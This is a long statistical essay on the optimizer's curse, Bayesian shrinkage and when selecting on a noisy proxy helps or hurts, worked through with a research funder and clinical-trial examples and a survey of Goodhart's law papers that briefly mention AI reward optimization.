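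The funder's top-rated project is probably the best if a few projects are worth vastly more than the rest and reviewers' errors are normally distributed. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, the top rating is mostly error, as in the earlier Pareto example.

### The optimizer's curse

Even a funder who is content with 26th place may be disappointed to learn that a project rated 82 is worth about 61.5. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this disappointment in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option, such as the profit from an investment, and recommend the option with the highest estimate. The paper shows that we should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average for the option it describes.

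The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. The winner's true value can't be higher than that, so on average the winning estimate is at least as high as the winner's true value, and strictly higher if errors can ever change which option wins. This happens even when nobody is optimistic. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses this effect to explain why the checkout lane you pick is slower than you expected and second dates are less exciting than first ones.

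In the simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normal error with an SD of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. With 30 options, it averages about 2.

Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values differ, but the figures they published were wrong. After a consultant, Tim Nieman, noticed the error, they issued a correction in 2007 with much larger values. For example, when the true values are one error SD apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally published. The original figures appear to compare the winning estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one. If so, the difference between the original and corrected figures measures how much value the chooser loses by sometimes picking the wrong option. All amounts in the table are in error SDs.

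| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best | Expected disappointment | Value lost by picking wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

On average, the top scorer falls furthest short of its estimate when the options are all equally good, and then it doesn't matter which one is chosen. The loss from choosing wrongly is greatest when the options differ enough to matter but not enough for the estimates to separate them. So a manager whose chosen projects regularly fall short of their forecasts can conclude that the forecasts are noisy, but not that another way of choosing would have done better.

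### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction. Before looking at the estimates, the chooser describes how true values are spread across options of this kind (the prior) and how accurate the estimates are. The chooser then uses Bayes' rule to revise each estimate and ranks the options by the revised estimates. In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman mentions a paper of his own, published a year later, that also used Bayesian methods and overlapped a good deal with theirs.

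With normal distributions, this means applying the regression formula from the previous section to every score, which statisticians call shrinkage. The original scores are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average for a given true value, but the chooser knows the score and wants to know the value. A revised estimate is right on average for a given score, including the winning one, so the chooser is no longer disappointed on average.

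Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong introduction to the paper, were uneasy about the prior. One asked where it should come from, and another worried that the method might only hide old mistakes. The worry is fair, because a wrong prior produces wrong corrections. If the funder believed that true values had an SD of 8 points instead of 6, it would shrink the 82 only to 66 and still be disappointed.

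But a chooser with many options can often estimate the prior from the options themselves, as an example in the comments shows. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is marked with an estimate of how many. The first is marked 50, with no error. The other nine are marked 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so the box marked 60 looks best, but each of these nine estimates has an error equal to one roll of a 20-sided die minus another.

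The dice errors have a variance of 66.5 and the nine printed numbers have a variance of about 71.5, so only about 7% of the variance is left for real differences in the number of coins. The nine numbers average 48.6. Keeping only 7% of the 60's distance from that average gives an estimate of about 49.4, just below the box known to contain 50. All nine boxes actually contained 45.

### When the correction changes the choice

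If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage pulls each one toward the same average by the same factor, so their order does not change. The funder would pick the same ten proposals but tell its board to expect less from them.

When some scores are noisier than others, the option with the highest score may not have the highest estimated true value. If true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, an option with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 has a reliability of one half, so its estimated true value is 1.5. An option with a score of 4 and an error variance of 4 has a reliability of one fifth, so its estimated true value is 0.8. The lower-scoring option is the better choice, and the noisier one would need a score above 7.5 to overtake it.

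In a larger example, Neyman imagined the director of a government program that tests 2,000 health interventions in randomized trials. The interventions' true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. Half the trials have errors with an SD of 1. The other half test more complicated interventions on fewer people, and their errors have an SD of 3. The director should estimate an intervention's quality at 50% of its measured result in a precise trial, but only 10% in a noisy one. A result of 10 in a noisy trial therefore gives an estimated quality of only 1, which is better than about 84% of interventions.

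The ten highest results will almost certainly all come from noisy trials, with an average result of about 8.4 and an average quality of about 0.84. If the director ranks by the shrunken estimates instead, the top ten will almost certainly all come from precise trials, with an average quality of about 1.9. So a director who ignores the difference in noise gets less than half the benefit. That director would do better to run only the thousand precise trials and take the ten highest results, because the thousand noisy trials push better candidates out of the top ten. Neyman concluded that the noisy trials were hardly worth running.

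He then raised the noisy group's average by one SD. The typical noisy intervention is now much better than the typical precise one, but the best-looking precise intervention will still probably look better than the best-looking noisy one, with estimates of around 2.3 and 2.0 respectively.

A reader of Neyman's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that these results depend on true quality and error having a similar spread. If the best intervention is 10 SDs better than average, normal errors barely affect its estimate. There is some evidence for this, which is the Cauchy case again. Another reader reported that a Cauchy distribution fits the results of more than 20,000 medical trials in the Cochrane database quite well, once each result is divided by its standard error (the typical size of its error). If so, a result twice its standard error should be shrunk heavily, and one a hundred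 times its standard error should barely be shrunk. How much to shrink an extraordinary score therefore depends mostly on whether extraordinary true values exist in that field, and the score alone is not enough to determine this.

Neyman replied that the chooser seldom knows how noisy a given study is. Published standard errors account for chance in who ended up in the trial, but not for flaws in the method or differences between the trial and the real world. He had already worked out what happens if the director cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart. The higher the result, the more likely it came from a noisy trial, and this can outweigh the better result. The expected quality is 0.64 for a result of 2.5 but only 0.52 for a result of 4.5, and it does not return to 0.64 until the result reaches about 6.4. Between 2.5 and 6.4, a lower score is often the better choice, even though the errors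 are independent of the true values.

The recovery at high scores comes from assuming that no trial has a noise level above 3. In a more realistic version, Neyman let the noise level vary continuously between trials without an upper limit. Expected quality then peaked at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and fell for higher results, because an extreme result was mainly evidence of a very noisy trial.

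## The argument that a noisy proxy is inefficient but not harmful

Very high results misled Neyman's director only because some trials were much noisier than others and the director could not tell which. If all the trials are equally noisy, and the true effects and the errors are normally distributed, interventions with higher results are always better on average. Some people defend imperfect measures in general on this basis.

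In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, written with Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas says he first took Goodhart's law to mean that anyone who optimises an imperfectly correlated proxy hard enough will not get what they wanted. He later came across a mathematical objection, and he credits Eric Neyman with first making its central observation clear to him. If score and value are jointly normal and positively correlated, the straight line derived earlier slopes upward, so each extra point of score adds the same amount of value on average. For the research funder, ten more points of score are worth 3.6 more points of true value, whether the score rises from 60 to 70 or from 90 to 100.

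Thomas writes that the proxy "is inefficient, but it's not doomed". Choosing the top 1% by score is worse than choosing the top 1% by true value, but better than choosing the top 2% by score or making any looser cut.

This argument is a good reply to the common reading of Goodhart's law because it shows that an imperfect correlation alone does not make strict selection harmful. Thomas reports it to show where it stops working.

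### The premises

Nobody disputes the algebra, so any doubt about the argument has to be about whether its assumptions fit the case at hand. There are four:

1. The errors are thin-tailed.
2. The errors do not depend on the true value in a harmful way.
3. The chooser selects from a fixed population of candidates.
4. The chooser cares about expected true value, not about finding the very best candidate or clearing a fixed bar.

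When a proxy's errors have thin tails, stricter selection shifts the mix of survivors further toward better candidates. Suppose two proposals are truly worth 55 and 60 points, and the funder considers only scores above 70. The weaker proposal needs an error of more than 15 points in its favour, while the better one needs more than 10. If the errors are normal with an SD of 8, the better proposal is 3.5 times as likely to get through. If the funder raises the bar to 90, it is nearly 15 times as likely.

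*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that the same effect holds for any error whose upper tail is lighter than an exponential, not just for normal errors. If true values have no ceiling, the average value of the survivors grows without limit as the bar rises, whatever the distribution of the values. Exponential errors are the boundary case. With the same SD of 8, the proposal worth 60 would be about 1.9 times as likely to get through as the one worth 55 at any high bar, so raising the bar would not increase its advantage. With heavier tails, the advantage shrinks toward nothing as the bar rises.

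The premise about dependence keeps the line sloping upward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the value V and the error X be jointly normal with a covariance c, so that the error may tend to be larger or smaller for better candidates. The slope of the line is then

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

They assume that values vary more than errors, which guarantees a positive slope. The funder's errors vary more than its values, but its slope would still turn negative only if value and error had a correlation below −0.75. Reviewers would have to mark down good projects so severely that scores fell as value rose. Anyone who compared a few old scores with results would notice, because the negative correlation would hold across the whole pile. So as long as everything is jointly normal, a positive overall correlation between score and value is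 enough for expected value to rise with score, and dependence between value and error can only change the slope. Without joint normality, a positive correlation is not enough, even if the errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of true value.

If the population is fixed, choosing more strictly discards candidates without changing the ones that remain, so the regression line for the whole population also describes the survivors. Thomas and Kwa count a fixed population among the strong assumptions of their model. A funder choosing among 1,000 finished proposals satisfies this assumption, but one that publishes its scoring rules and then receives proposals written to fit them does not. The Illinois corn breeders violated it in every generation by growing new candidates from the winners, and training a language model to score well may violate it too.

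If the funder cares about expected value, the upward slope of the line is a reason to choose the highest score. Suppose instead that the funder needs a project worth at least 75 points, because anything less would not repay the cost of running the programme. The top-rated proposal out of 1,000 has about a 0.4% chance of being worth that much, and the top-rated out of a million has about a 6% chance. Selecting from more proposals still helps, but this funder could reasonably say that the proxy failed in both cases.

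People often assume the normal case without arguing for it. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested that it should hold in a complex system subject to small disturbances, because any effect there is roughly a sum of many small, separate influences, and such sums are close to normal. The commenter added that this no longer applies under strong optimization, because the disturbances are not small. There is also a statistical problem, since a sum that is close to normal near the middle can be far from normal several SDs out, where strict selection takes its candidates from.

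### Benign, weak and strong

Majka and El-Mhamdi define four possible outcomes of selecting more strongly on a proxy. They consider only candidates whose score U is above a threshold u, and let u rise toward the highest possible score. The definitions depend on how two quantities behave: the correlation between score and true value V among those candidates, Corr(V, U | U > u), and their average true value, E[V | U > u].

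| Outcome | Correlation above the bar | Average true value above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to the highest possible value |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to the highest possible value |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of the highest possible value |
| Strong | No condition | Falls to the lowest possible value |

A normal distribution has no highest possible value, so the average true value has to grow without limit, and it does. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the normal case as their example of benign Goodhart.

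As written, the definitions overlap. Any case of strong Goodhart also counts as weak Goodhart, since an average that falls to the lowest possible value is below the highest. The normal case also counts as no Goodhart, because the correlation falls toward zero but is still positive at every bar. Presumably the score is meant to count as one that "stays informative" only if the correlation stays above some fixed positive level. A theorem of El-Mhamdi and Hoang about power laws, the family that includes the Pareto distribution, gives a clearer example of no Goodhart. If the values have a heavier tail than the errors, the correlation among top scorers goes to 1.

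In their older paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak" and "strong" differently. They look mainly at the correlation between proxy and goal, and call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation is near zero among top scorers and strong if it is negative. They class the case of normal distributions as a very weak form of the law.

The two papers agree that Goodhart's law takes its weak form when the error is exponential and the true value is spread evenly over a fixed range. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that beyond a certain cutoff the correlation is exactly zero and the average true value stops rising. Suppose true values range from 0 to 100, and the errors are large enough that the overall correlation is 0.6, as it is for the funder. The average true value then reaches about 70 once the chooser keeps only the top 36% of scores, and stays there even if the chooser keeps only the top one in a million.

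The two papers disagree when the error follows a power law. The average true value then rises before falling back to the population average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart because the correlation among top scorers is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe strong Goodhart in their text as a fall in the expected value, but their formal definition requires it to fall to the lowest possible value. A return to the average does not meet that definition, and they classify the case as weak in their summary of earlier results.

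*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the terms in a third way. It reserves "benign" for cases where the value has a heavier tail than the error, and describes a weak regime in which the correlation falls to zero from above and "optimization becomes useless". Taken literally, this description would put the normal case in the weak regime, even though further selection in the normal case keeps raising the expected value.

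### How the correlation fades

A score can lose most of its correlation with value among the top candidates, as it did among the funder's ten finalists, and still be worth following, because each extra point of score goes with 0.36 more points of value on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out how fast the correlation fades in the normal case, assuming independent errors. If the chooser keeps the top fraction α of candidates, and ε is the error's SD divided by the value's SD, then for small α the correlation among those kept is approximately

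ρ_α ≈ 1 / (ε × √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π)).

The square root is an approximation of something simpler, the number of SDs between the cutoff and the average score. If we call this number z, the formula becomes

ρ_α ≈ 1/(εz).

The split V = bU + W used earlier gives the same result. Above a high cutoff, the scores have an SD of about σ_U/z, so bU, the part of value that the score explains, has an SD of about ρσ_V/z. The remainder W keeps its full SD of σ_V√(1 − ρ²). Dividing the first SD by the second gives ρ/(z√(1 − ρ²)) = 1/(εz), which is nearly the same as the correlation above the cutoff when it is small. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the correlation falls in proportion to 1/z even if value and error are correlated, as long as they are jointly normal.

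The table gives exact figures for the funder, whose ε is 4/3.

| Candidates kept | Correlation among them | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 50.0 |
| Top 10% | 0.29 | 56.3 |
| Top 1% | 0.23 | 59.6 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.19 | 62.1 |
| Top one in a million | 0.14 | 67.8 |
| Top one in a trillion | 0.10 | 75.8 |

The correlation halves when the funder discards the bottom 90%, but after that it fades "extremely slowly", as El-Mhamdi and Hoang put it. Tightening the cutoff from one in a thousand to one in a trillion only cuts it from 0.19 to 0.10. The approximate formula is too high at moderate cutoffs (it gives 0.33 for the top 1%) and is close only at extreme ones. The average true value rises with each stricter cutoff in the table. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot the same steady rise for a far better proxy, whose errors have an SD 1/256 that of the true values.

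They also give a rule of thumb that the chooser is "essentially fine" as long as the selected fraction α is larger than about exp(−1/(2ε²)). This allows selection down to about one candidate in 50 billion at an overall correlation of 0.99, but only down to the top 12% at 0.9 and the top 75% at the funder's 0.6. In the normal case, the rule shows how far the score can still rank the survivors well, and selecting beyond that point does not reduce their expected value. The top 75% of proposals have an average true value of 51.5, and the top 1% average 59.6. A funder who treated the rule as a limit on safe selection would do almost no selecting and miss this gain.

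### Three meanings of "bounded loss"

Defenders of imperfect proxies sometimes say that the loss from using one is bounded. This can mean that selection never does worse than picking at random, that it always achieves some fixed share of the possible gain, or that it never falls more than some fixed amount short of perfect selection. These claims depend on different assumptions, and the last one is false when the proxy and the target are jointly normal.

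For selection to be no worse than chance, the errors only have to be independent of the values. Thin tails are not necessary. A candidate with true value v clears a bar t if its error is greater than t − v, and the probability of this is p(v) = P(X > t − v). Better candidates need smaller errors, so p(v) never falls as v rises. The average true value above the bar is an average of all the true values, weighted by p(v), so

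E[V | U > t] = E[V × p(V)] / E[p(V)] ≥ E[V].

The inequality holds because weights that never decrease with v cannot pull the average down. The same reasoning applies to picking the top scorer of n candidates, since a better candidate is at least as likely to beat its rivals. Even with extremely heavy-tailed errors, the weights can at worst become equal, in which case the chosen candidate is average in expectation.

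Strong Goodhart, as Majka and El-Mhamdi formally define it, therefore cannot happen when errors are independent, because an average candidate is better than the worst possible one. The result also casts doubt on the earlier best-of-n simulation in which the winner was worse than a random candidate, since that must have been chance variation if the errors were independent of the values.

How reassuring this is depends on how good a random candidate is. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the word "catastrophic" for a case in which the chooser ends up no worse off than at the start, and worried that an AI company might take the theorem as proof that optimizing does no harm even in the worst case. Kwa replied that the word was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. He added that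 a random outcome can be terrible if it means a very capable AI system putting the world into a random state. For the funder, a random proposal is a decent project, so the loss is the cost of the reviews.

When score and value are jointly normal, selection always captures the same share of the possible gain, as the earlier best-of-n table showed. For the funder, that share is 60%, whether it keeps the top tenth or the top millionth.

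As in that table, the shortfall in points grows without limit as selection gets stricter. Compared with perfect selection, the funder loses 4.2 points on average when it keeps the top 10%, 6.4 for the top 1%, 11.9 for the top one in a million and 17.2 for the top one in a trillion. If true values have a ceiling and the errors are normal, the shortfall eventually shrinks to zero as the selected candidates approach the ceiling.

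Another comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a different kind of bound, which Cassidy Laidlaw proved in a 2025 paper. It limits the gap between the proxy and the true reward for an AI system's new policy, meaning its way of choosing actions. The limit depends on how well the two rewards correlate under an older reference policy and on the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which becomes large if the new policy often does things that the old one rarely did.

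For a chooser who keeps the top fraction α of a population, this divergence equals 1/α − 1, so capping it limits how strict the selection can be. A standard inequality then limits the average error of the selected candidates to σ_X√(1/α − 1) above the overall average, whatever the shape of the tails, provided the variance is finite. For the funder's top 1%, this means they are overrated by at most about 80 points on average. The bound is much higher than the 17 points that normal errors produce because it must hold for any error distribution with the same SD. The comment also warns that the cap is restrictive in practice. The new policy cannot be vastly more likely than the old one to reach any particular outcome, so the cap probably helps only if the old policy is already capable.

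## When measurement errors can be very large

The optimistic argument requires errors with thin tails. To see how much this matters, we can change only the shape of the error distribution and keep the other premises, including the independence of error and value.

### The cheapest way to a high score

Among high scorers, the most common combination of value and error is the least improbable one. A score of 98 is 48 points above the average. With the funder's normally distributed errors, the most likely combination behind that score is a project about 17 points better than average and an error of about 31 points. A project of exactly average quality would need an error of 48 points to score 98, and that combination is about 650 times less likely.

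The probability densities of independent deviations multiply, so their negative logarithms add. For a normal distribution, the negative logarithm grows with the square of the deviation, so two moderate deviations are likelier than one huge one with the same total, as with the two traits behind a large fortune. For an exponential tail, it grows in proportion to the deviation, so if value and error have the same scale, every way of splitting a given total between them is equally likely.

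With heavier tails, the negative log of the probability density grows more and more slowly as the deviation increases. Suppose it equals the square root of the deviation, ignoring a constant. Two deviations of 50 then add up to 14.1, while a single deviation of 100 gives 10, so the single deviation is about 60 times as likely. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that if value and error share such a tail, a top score comes almost entirely from one or the other, with even odds. If the error has the heavier tail, the odds shift toward error as the score rises, and in the limit nearly every top scorer is an ordinary candidate with an enormous error.

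*Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) borrows an everyday example of this from a textbook on heavy tails. If a random group of people has a high average height, probably everyone in it is fairly tall. But if a random group has a high average number of Twitter followers, probably one member is famous and the rest are ordinary. The textbook calls the first pattern a conspiracy and the second a catastrophe.

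### Three limits

Thomas and Kwa turned the heavy-tailed case into a theorem in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical sequel to their first essay. It says that as the bar t rises,

E[V | V + X > t] → E[V],

so that the survivors are, on average, no better than candidates drawn at random. The theorem needs V and X to be independent and V to have a finite average. It also needs two conditions on the tails:

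- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. Roughly, when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. Pareto and log-normal errors qualify.
- The value has a lighter tail than the error by more than a linear factor. For some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) must go to zero.

The second condition is needed because a small fraction of candidates with very high true values can keep the average up. Suppose that among candidates scoring above t, a fraction 1/t got there through their true value and the rest through error. That fraction has values of at least t, so it adds about t × 1/t = 1 to the average, however large t is. For the gain to vanish, the fraction must shrink faster than 1/t. If both tails are Pareto with α = 3 and the errors are twice as large as the values,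 errors above a high t are only 2³ = 8 times as common as values above it. About one in nine top scorers then has a true value above t, and the average value of those selected keeps growing with t.

The proof groups the candidates above the bar by true value. Among candidates with ordinary values, a slightly better one is barely more likely to clear the bar than a slightly worse one, because the error's tail is so flat. Very bad candidates are too rare to matter. Candidates that combine a fairly high value with a fairly large error are rare because the errors are subexponential, and candidates whose value alone nearly clears the bar are rare because V has a lighter tail than the error. So nearly all the candidates above the bar have ordinary values, in nearly the same proportions as before selection.

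The optimistic argument relies on the converse theorem, under which the survivors' average value rises without limit if the error tails are thin enough and true values have no ceiling. The exact condition on the tails is that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, so each further unit of error becomes increasingly unlikely. The tail must also fall smoothly. If errors can take only a few widely spaced values, the average may keep fluctuating.

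When true values have a ceiling, *Whether or Where?* gives one formula for all cases. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls per unit of error, far out in the tail. At extreme scores, the distribution of true values is the original one with each value v reweighted by e^(λv). If λ is infinite, only the best candidates keep any weight, and if λ is zero, all the weights are equal, so the average true value is that of the whole population.

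The table applies this to true values spread evenly from 0 to 100, with an overall correlation of 0.6 between score and value.

| Error | λ | Average value at extreme scores | How the best of n gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Infinite | 100 | Very slowly |
| Laplace | Positive | 75 | Quickly, then no further change |
| Pareto, log-normal, Student's t | Zero | 50 | Rises, peaks and falls back |

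In the normal case the distance to the ceiling shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(2 ln n), so going from a thousand candidates to a million closes less than a third of the remaining distance. In the heavy-tailed case the chooser's gain can peak at a very small pool size. Student's t is a bell-shaped curve with Pareto-like tails, which are heavier when its parameter ν is lower. When half the candidates are good and half bad, *Whether or Where?* finds the best pool size to be 5 candidates for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and 22 to 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed these pool sizes and mostly reduced the chooser's gain at the peak.

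With ν = 30, the winner's value must also eventually fall as the pool grows, but in the simulations it was still rising at 512 candidates, the largest pool. The simulated winner mentioned earlier that did worse than a random candidate came from a separate set of runs. It did worse because the errors in those runs were widest for the worst candidates, not because of heavy tails or chance.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical work on log-normal errors suggested that stricter selection first raises the true value, then lowers it, then raises it to a new high, though they had doubts about the numerics. Since λ is zero for log-normal errors, the theorem implies that the true value must eventually return to the average as selection gets stricter, even if the second rise is real.

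### Errors that can never mislead

All these theorems describe what happens in the limit. A chooser with a finite pool would find it more useful to know when a higher score is better at every level. The expected true value never falls as the score rises, for any population of true values, if and only if the error's density is *log-concave*. This means that as the error moves away from its most likely value, each extra unit reduces the density by at least as large a proportion as the one before.

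In the earlier example of two projects worth 55 and 60 points, the weaker one always needs five more points of error to reach the same score. Suppose needing those extra points reduces the likelihood by at least as large a factor at high scores as at low ones. Then the odds favoring the better project cannot fall as the score rises. The same holds for every pair of values, so the average value cannot fall as the score rises either.

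Normal, exponential, Laplace and logistic errors are all log-concave. For normal errors, the slope of expected true value against score is the variance in true value among candidates with the same score, divided by the variance of the error. For the funder that is 4.8² / 8² = 0.36, the same slope as before. The formula holds for any distribution of true values, and the slope is never negative because a variance cannot be negative.

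*Whether or Where?* also proves the converse, that if the error is not log-concave, there is a population with two levels of quality in which a higher score indicates lower expected quality over some range. Log-concavity is a stricter requirement than thin tails, since a density can have normal tails and still not be log-concave closer to the center.

### One gross error in a thousand

Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and reviewers' errors are also normal with variance 1. Suppose also that one score in a thousand is affected by a mistake, such as a reviewer confusing two proposals or someone typing a number into the wrong row. The errors in these scores are still normal, but their variance is 100 (an SD of 10).

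A candidate with score u has an expected value of u/2 if the error is ordinary and u/101 if it is gross. The overall expected value at a given score is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each kind of error is at that score.

| Score | Share of candidates with a gross error | Expected true value | Expected true value without gross errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 1.99 | 2.0 |
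| 5 | 6% | 2.35 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 49% | 1.56 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 96% | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.08 | 4.0 |

Up to a score of 5, the gross errors hardly matter. Between 5 and 7 the expected value falls from 2.35 to 0.21, and a candidate who scores 8 is on average barely better than one picked at random. The gross errors lower the overall correlation only from 0.71 to 0.69, so the problem is hard to detect from the correlation.

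These errors are technically light-tailed because they are a mixture of two normal distributions, so the converse theorem applies and the expected value eventually rises without limit, but only by 1/101 per point of score. A candidate would need a score of nearly 240 for the expected value to get back to its peak of about 2.36. Even a gross error would have to be about 24 SDs out to produce that score, so no chooser will ever benefit from the rise.

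The damage is just as plain if the chooser keeps the best of n.

| Candidates | Winner's true value, no gross errors | Winner's true value, one gross error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.32 |

The winner's value peaks at about 1.85 with 300 to 400 candidates. A pool of 10,000 contains about ten candidates with gross measurement errors, and one of them nearly always wins.

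The optimistic argument fails here because of rare gross errors, which few people would think to check for. Someone who compared a hundred old scores with the truth would most likely see none and would reasonably conclude that the errors were normal. *Whether or Where?* makes the general point that if even a small share of errors comes from a heavy-tailed distribution, the winner's value must eventually return to the average as the pool grows. Until then, the effect on the best of n is at most n times that share, times the range of true values. Halving the share doubles the pool size at which such errors could first show up, and no test on a finite pool can rule out a downturn in a larger one.

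A funder can sometimes tell from the scores alone that expected true value falls as scores rise. If the true values are normal, Cunningham's version of Tweedie's formula implies that this happens wherever the logarithm of the density of scores curves upward. On a log scale, a histogram of normal scores curves downward everywhere. In the example, the histogram starts to curve upward at a score of about 5.1, exactly where the expected true value peaks. The funder would need a very large number of proposals to see this, because only about one candidate in 2,000 scores above 5.

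Scoring the top candidates a second time is an easier remedy. A candidate who scored 8 because of a typing mistake will probably score close to 0 the next time.

### Rejecting outliers

Statisticians knew much of this long before anyone connected it with Goodhart's law, because they had studied how to treat an observation that conflicts with everything else one knows. In 1961 Bruno de Finetti gave a simple example in which someone who reasons by Bayes' rule and allows for fat-tailed noise discounts outliers. A. P. Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 studied how an estimate of a single quantity changes as the observation becomes more extreme.

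*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of this work. When two sources of information conflict, a model built from normal distributions gives a compromise estimate, which can be at odds with both. A model with heavy tails typically favors one source and, as the conflict becomes extreme, wholly or partly rejects the other.

In the funder's case, the two sources of information are proposals in general and the rating of this one. If ratings can contain huge errors and projects are never hugely valuable, a sensible estimate for a proposal rated absurdly high is close to the average. Statisticians regarded this as a strength, because one bad reading could no longer ruin an estimate. But it is a problem for someone who picks the highest rating, because that rating is the one most likely to deserve rejection. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution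 that the proofs fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use, so the parallel with the funder's case is most secure for a single score and a single value.

### Heavy tails that do no harm

Heavy-tailed errors are harmful only when the true values have a lighter tail. If the values have the heavier tail, Thomas and Kwa's theorem applies with value and error swapped. Among candidates above a very high bar, the average error is then close to its average over all candidates, and value accounts for the rest of the score. For example, a venture investor whose best companies are worth a thousand times the typical one can tolerate valuations that are occasionally wrong by a factor of ten.

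Even when the errors have the heavier tail, a fairly heavy tail in the values delays the downturn. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compute an example with a nearly perfect proxy, whose errors have an SD 1/256 that of the values. Both follow power laws, with a tail exponent (the α of the Pareto distribution) of 2.5 for the errors and 6 for the values. The value of the selected candidates starts to fall only when the chooser accepts about one in four million.

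Heavy tails can also leave the regression line straight. Suppose each proposal belongs to a field, and value and error are normal within each field but are both multiplied by a scale that varies between fields. In a field where projects matter ten times as much, the reviewers' errors are also ten times as large. The slope of value on score is 0.36 within every field, so it is 0.36 overall, even if the scales vary so widely that values, errors and scores all have heavy tails. Distributions built this way are called elliptical, because they keep the elliptical contours of the normal scatter plot. The case of Neyman's director, whose noisiest trials misled him, differed only in that the noise varied between trials but the size of the true effects did not.

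Strictly, this breaks the independence assumption, since a huge value suggests a large scale and therefore a large error, positive or negative. But the errors still do not favour bad projects over good ones, and stricter selection keeps raising the expected value of the chosen projects at the same rate.

Whether harder selection helps depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare compared with extreme true values, and on whether the two tend to occur together, so the shape of the errors alone is not enough to tell.

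### Why errors look normal

The argument that errors are normal because they are sums of many small influences relies on the central limit theorem, which describes the middle of the distribution. How far into the tails the normal approximation holds depends on the influences.

For example, let an error be the sum of 100 independent pieces, each following Student's t with ν = 3. The chance that this sum falls below any given level differs from the normal figure by at most about one percentage point, so a histogram of a few hundred such errors would look like a bell curve. But a normal error exceeds 10 SDs about once in 10²³ cases, whereas this sum does so about once in 45,000. A sum that large occurs because one of the pieces is huge, and any of the hundred can be the huge one.

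Cunningham applies the same reasoning to the economist Scott Sumner's claim that extreme events generally have several causes. One of Sumner's examples is Bob Beamon's long jump of 8.9 metres in 1968. Cunningham thinks the jump was so far outside the normal pattern that one big cause is more likely than a coincidence of small ones. He says he is unsure about Sumner's other cases, the Great Depression and Italy's high death rate from COVID.

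A sum of many influences has thin tails if each influence is limited in size. A reviewer who marks twenty criteria from 1 to 5 cannot be wrong by more than 80 points in total. This is a good reason to use bounded scales, though they also limit how high an exceptional project can score.

### How strict is too strict

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for errors that follow a power law: it may do harm to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than

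α = √(1/ρ² − 1),

which is the ratio of the error's SD to the value's. With a correlation of 0.9, the chooser should go no further than the top 49%. With 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and keeping the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. For the funder, with a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives a figure above 100%, which would rule out any selection at all.

These numbers are alarming, but seem much too strict. The rule marks roughly where the correlation among the survivors can turn negative for small errors. We can calculate directly where the average true value peaks, using the paper's set-up, in which true values are spread evenly (here from 0 to 100), errors have a tail exponent of 2.5, and the overall correlation is 0.9.

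| Candidates kept | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All | 50 |
| Top 49% | 75 |
| Top 10% | 90 |
| Top 1% | 78 |
| Top 0.1% | 63 |

Stricter selection helps until about the top 10%, and even the top 1% is better on average than the top 49%. Part of the gap seems to come from the paper's scaling, which uses an SD of √12 instead of 1/√12 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The paper's qualitative warning still holds after the correction. With a correlation of 0.9, which most fields would regard as excellent, someone who keeps one candidate in a thousand loses more than two-thirds of the gain they would get by keeping the top 10%.

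### Hits, forecasts and website tests

Whether real errors outrun real values varies by field, and there is work pointing each way.

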